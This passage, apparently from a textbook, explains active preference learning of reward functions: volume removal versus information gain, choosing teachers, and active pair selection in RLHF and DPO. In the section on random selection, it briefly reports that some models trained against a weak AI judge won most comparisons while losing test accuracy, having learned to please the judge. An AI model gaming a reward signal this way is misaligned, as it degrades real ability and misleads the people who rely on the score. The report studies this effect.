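Instead of asking for a demonstration, the agent can show the expert two behaviours, A and B, and ask which is better. An expert can often judge a behaviour without being able to produce it. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, give the examples of moving a robot arm with many joints and carrying out an aggressive driving manoeuvre. Even when people can demonstrate a task, they may not want the robot to copy them. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cite evidence that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

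### A comparison as a label

Suppose the reward of a behaviour is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and cost. If Φ(A) is the list of A's features and w the list of unknown weights, the reward is w · Φ(A). The expert prefers A to B exactly when

w · ψ > 0, where ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B).

The weights for which w · ψ = 0 form a hyperplane through the origin, and the answer shows which side the true weights lie on. This is the halfspace problem from earlier sections, with ψ as the state, w as the candidate and the expert's choice as the label.

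For example, a taxi passenger might care only about time and money. Route A is 10 minutes faster than route B and costs €3 more, so a passenger who picks A values a minute at more than 30 cents. If the learner knows the value is between zero and €1.60, it can halve this range as it halved the corridor, first asking the passenger to choose between two routes where each minute saved costs 80 cents. Four correct answers narrow the range to 10 cents.

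*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) models a fallible expert as picking A with the logistic probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·ψ)). The direction of ψ determines which trade-off the question tests, and its length determines how reliable the answer is. Suppose one euro is one unit of reward and the passenger values a minute at 40 cents. Route A above is then better by 1, so the passenger picks it 73% of the time. If A were 100 minutes faster and €30 more expensive, the question would still test whether a minute is worth 30 cents, but A would be better by 10 and the passenger would almost always pick it. An agent that generates its own comparisons can therefore reduce the noise by making the differences larger, as long as such behaviours are possible and the weighted sum still describes the expert's preferences.

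A comparison between two behaviours gives at most one bit of information, while a demonstration can give much more. Bıyık and colleagues therefore start with demonstrations and use comparisons to refine what the learner has inferred from them. They offer a proof that this order gives at least as much information as the reverse. The proof works for a single comparison but has a gap for a series, because the learner picks its questions one at a time and the best first question doesn't always begin the best series.

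### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues choose questions by a rule called volume removal. The learner starts with a probability distribution over all weight vectors of length at most 1. In the form that Bıyık and Sadigh give, it asks about the pair with the highest score

min{E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)]}

where P(A | w) is the probability that an expert with weights w picks A, and the averages are over the current distribution.

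If the expert never errs, P(A | w) is 0 or 1, and the first average is the share of the remaining weight vectors that the answer "A" would rule out. The highest possible score is ½, so the rule is greedy halving, much as in ALuMA, except that the learner constructs its questions instead of taking them from a pool. If the expert can err, an answer multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of that answer under that candidate, and the "volume removed" is the total weight lost before rescaling.

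A guarantee for greedy halving carries over to the volume removal rule. If the best strategy removes a certain volume in k questions, the rule removes at least 1 − ε times that volume in k · ln(1/ε) questions, ignoring errors from sampling and from the search for the best pair. With ε = 0.05, it removes at least 95% of that volume in about three times as many questions.

But with a fallible expert, a learner can remove volume without learning anything. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that comparing two identical behaviours gets the highest possible score. The expert can only pick at random, so both averages are ½, and no pair can do better because the two averages always add up to 1. Each answer halves the weight of every candidate, and rescaling then restores the original distribution. After 20 such questions, the learner has removed all but a millionth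 of the original volume and learned nothing. Edge cutting failed in the same way on the random question in Chen and colleagues' example.

In practice, learners that use volume removal rarely ask about identical behaviours. The search for the best pair usually stops at a local optimum, and Bıyık and colleagues argue that the method works because of this. However, in simulations by Bıyık and Sadigh, a learner that optimised each question separately did poorly in two of five tasks, probably because the search got stuck. It also took between 79 and 189 seconds per question. Their alternative draws 500,000 random pairs in advance and selects ten questions at a time, discarding those that are too similar. This took about four to six seconds per question and clearly did better than random questions, many of which were redundant. Ten people then answered 150 questions each in two tasks. About 70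 answers were enough for sensible driving, and about 100 for tossing a ball into the basket the person preferred.

### How information gain repairs the rule

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with expected information gain, the measure used in an earlier section for questions about single states. It subtracts the expert's own randomness, so a choice between identical behaviours scores zero.

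The taxi passenger shows the difference. Suppose a minute is worth either 50 cents or 10 cents to the passenger, with equal probability, and one euro is again one unit of reward. The learner can ask about four pairs of routes:

| Route A compared with route B | P(A) if a minute is worth 50 cents | P(A) if it is worth 10 cents | Volume-removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
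| identical | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 minute faster, €0.30 dearer | 55% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 15 minutes faster, €4.50 dearer | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 15 minutes faster, €2.50 dearer | 99% | 27% | 0.37 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the learner considers both answers equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. An expert who picks one of the routes 95% of the time leaves 0.28 bits of that uncertainty, so the answer gives 0.72 bits of information. Volume removal scores the first three questions equally, although the third gives about 100 times as much information as the second. It also ranks the fourth question below a choice between identical routes, although the fourth gives half a bit.

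This preference for clear questions also suits people. In another example from the 2019 paper, a robot that can move at up to 10 metres per second halves the range of possible speeds by asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a question few people could answer. To test the two rules, Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those questions.

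The learner can also offer the expert a third answer, "about equal". Pairs of identical behaviours then no longer get the highest volume-removal score, because the learner can partly predict that answer. In simulations of four tasks, this option improved volume removal, but learning was still faster with information gain, whether or not the option was offered.

Neither rule has a useful bound on the number of comparisons. The 2019 paper claimed the same kind of guarantee for information gain as for volume removal, but Bıyık and colleagues withdrew the claim in 2020. The gain from a question can grow as other answers come in, so it lacks the adaptive submodularity that the proof for greedy learners requires. They also acknowledged that the guarantee for volume removal is a poor guide to how well the robot learns. If the learner has a finite list of candidates and can keep the expert's error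 rate below a known limit, Nowak's theorem still gives a direct bound.

The same property of information gain affects the rule for when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues score each question by its information gain minus its cost, and prove a theorem that the robot should stop exactly when no question has a positive score. This can be too early. Suppose one of four equally likely rooms has a leak, the robot can ask about one room at a time, the answers are always correct, and each question has a cost equivalent to 0.85 bits. The first question gains only 0.81 bits, so the robot would stop immediately. If it continued until it found the leak, it would gain two bits and need 2.25 questions on average, for an average total cost of 1.91 bits. Later questions gain more because fewer rooms remain.

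### Choosing between reward functions

A designer usually tries several versions of a reward function and keeps the one that produces the best behaviour in testing. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns this process into a series of queries. The learner proposes a small set of reward functions, and the designer picks the one that works best in a training environment. From this choice, the learner infers only that the chosen function produces behaviour in that environment that is good by the designer's true standard.

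A designer who chooses between two reward functions is therefore comparing the behaviours they produce, and the learner can again select the set with the highest expected information gain. In the corridor, it would not ask the designer to choose between the dock reward and the penalty reward, because both produce the same behaviour there. The same question would be informative in the ring, where the two rewards send the robot in different directions. Mindermann and colleagues found that their method did substantially better in new environments than learning from a single reward function written by the designer. It could also infer a non-linear reward from questions about linear ones, which are easier for people to understand.

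### Choosing which teacher to ask

When several people can answer, the learner can choose the teacher as well as the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common model in which each annotator has a separate reliability coefficient, β. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that a less rational teacher, with a lower β, is often more informative than a more rational one.

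A learner can infer how much better one behaviour is than another from how often the teacher makes mistakes. Suppose the learner knows that A is better than B, but not whether it is better by 0.5 or by 4. A teacher with β = 10 picks A more than 99% of the time in both cases, so the answer gives only about 0.003 bits of information about the size of the difference. A teacher with β = 1 picks A 62% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second, so the answer gives 0.17 bits. The size of the difference matters if the agent has to weigh it against something else, such as a risk.

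For other questions, the more reliable teacher is better. If A is either better or worse by 3, the answer carries almost exactly one bit with β = 10 and 0.72 bits with β = 1. In both cases, the learner must know each teacher's β.

### Comparisons for training language models

Developers of language models use comparisons on a large scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to these choices using the logistic formula above. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original 2017 method already chose its comparisons actively. It trained several reward models and selected the pairs on which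 they disagreed most, which is a form of query by committee.

Many later methods come from the classical theory of experimental design. The learner keeps a confidence interval for the difference in reward between the two responses in each pair. It then asks about the pair with the widest interval, or the pair whose comparison would most reduce the overall uncertainty about the weights. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that these rules ignore where the interval lies. Suppose one pair's interval runs from 1 to 5 and another's runs from −0.6 to 1. The first interval is wider, but it is entirely above zero, so the learner already knows which response in that pair is better. It doesn't yet know this for the second pair, because that interval includes zero.

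The greedy rule asks about the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty, which is the smallest amount by which the pair's interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. This is 0.6 for the second pair and negative for the first, whose interval already excludes zero. In an example with d features, each question concerns one feature, and every true weight is 1 except for one small weight ε. A learner that picks the widest interval needs order d/ε² answers, because it asks about every feature as often as it asks about the hardest one. The greedy rule needs order d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 200.

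Zhao and Jun also present a second algorithm with a general bound, which they believe is the first for this problem to reflect the difficulty of the particular set of pairs. To identify the better response in every pair, it needs on the order of

ρ* + d²/κ

comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For each pair, divide the variance of the estimated reward difference, scaled to one question, by the square of the true difference. The largest of these ratios, under the best possible division of questions among the pairs, is ρ*. The number κ shrinks as the reward differences grow, because nearly certain answers reveal little about the exact weights. Zhao and Jun prove a lower bound that matches the ρ* term up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the largest reward difference.

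The constants are again too large for planning. With 10 features, 1,000 pairs, reward differences of up to 2 and a 5% risk of failure, the warm-up phase alone takes several million comparisons. The algorithm also asks every question from its main phase a second time, because its confidence intervals are valid only for questions chosen in advance.

Zhao and Jun recommend asking about near-ties, whereas maximising information gain means avoiding them. The rules differ because Zhao and Jun want the reward model to rank every pair correctly, including pairs of almost equal responses, which requires many answers about close cases, while a learner that only needs good weights, or a good enough policy, can leave near-ties undecided. Zhao and Jun report that, on real preference datasets, their methods learn from fewer comparisons than earlier ones.

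### Where the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. A neural network learns its features during training, so neither the features nor their number is fixed. Even if a developer froze the network and used 4,000 of its internal values as features, d² would be 16 million. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that design-based methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good those approximations are for deep networks.

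The bound also assumes a single set of true weights, but language models learn from many people. Suppose half the annotators consider response A better by 3 and the other half consider it worse by 3. Together they pick each response half the time, so a learner that assumes a single expert will conclude that the two are equally good. More answers strengthen this conclusion, although almost no annotator is indifferent. Even among the few participants in Bıyık and Sadigh's driving study, most of whom had similar preferences, one preferred a collision to leaving the road. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) states the assumption explicitly for a method that combines demonstrations with comparisons. The reward must stay the same over time, and the distribution over its weights must have a single peak, whereas a divided group of annotators produces two.

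The theory also assumes that the noise is independent each time the learner repeats a question. Asking a different annotator avoids repeating one person's mistake, but the answers may then reflect different preferences.

### When random selection does as well

Active selection has to do better than random selection to justify the extra work. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their online version, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge (another AI model) compares some of them, and the developer updates the model before the next round.

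The active rule first keeps the prompts for which the model's responses are least predictable. It then selects the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, a score based on how much more likely a response has become since DPO training began. Unlike Zhao and Jun's rule, it therefore favours pairs on which the model already has a clear preference. The baseline picked pairs at random, with the same number of labels.

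Oh and colleagues trained four models with up to seven billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before DPO. Active selection had almost the same win rate as random selection, and a lower one with some judges. It also took about 20 times as long per round. Oh and colleagues suggest that earlier training already gave the models most of what they need, and that the models' responses vary enough to make even a random pair informative.

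With the weakest judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10 percentage points. They had learned to produce responses the judge preferred at the expense of other abilities. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model trained with it, and this result shows why measuring the number of comparisons is not enough.

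Active selection helped most with Gemma-2B, a small model that was prone to collapse during harmlessness training. With random pairs, its average accuracy fell by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, because some runs failed badly. With active selection, accuracy changed by less than half a point. The win rate did not improve, and the benefit was much smaller for two of the other models.

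These experiments are strong evidence against this rule for models of this size, but only weak evidence against active selection in general, because Oh and colleagues tested no other active rule. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several rules for choosing the next pair from uncertain estimates of each response's quality. It finds that one fixed heuristic for choosing pairs works well only with DPO, so a rule's value may depend on the training method. Active selection has more to offer when each comparison requires careful work by a specialist, as in the medical applications that Zhao and Jun mention, than when an AI judge supplies inexpensive labels. Oh and colleagues did not test a case that required specialists.
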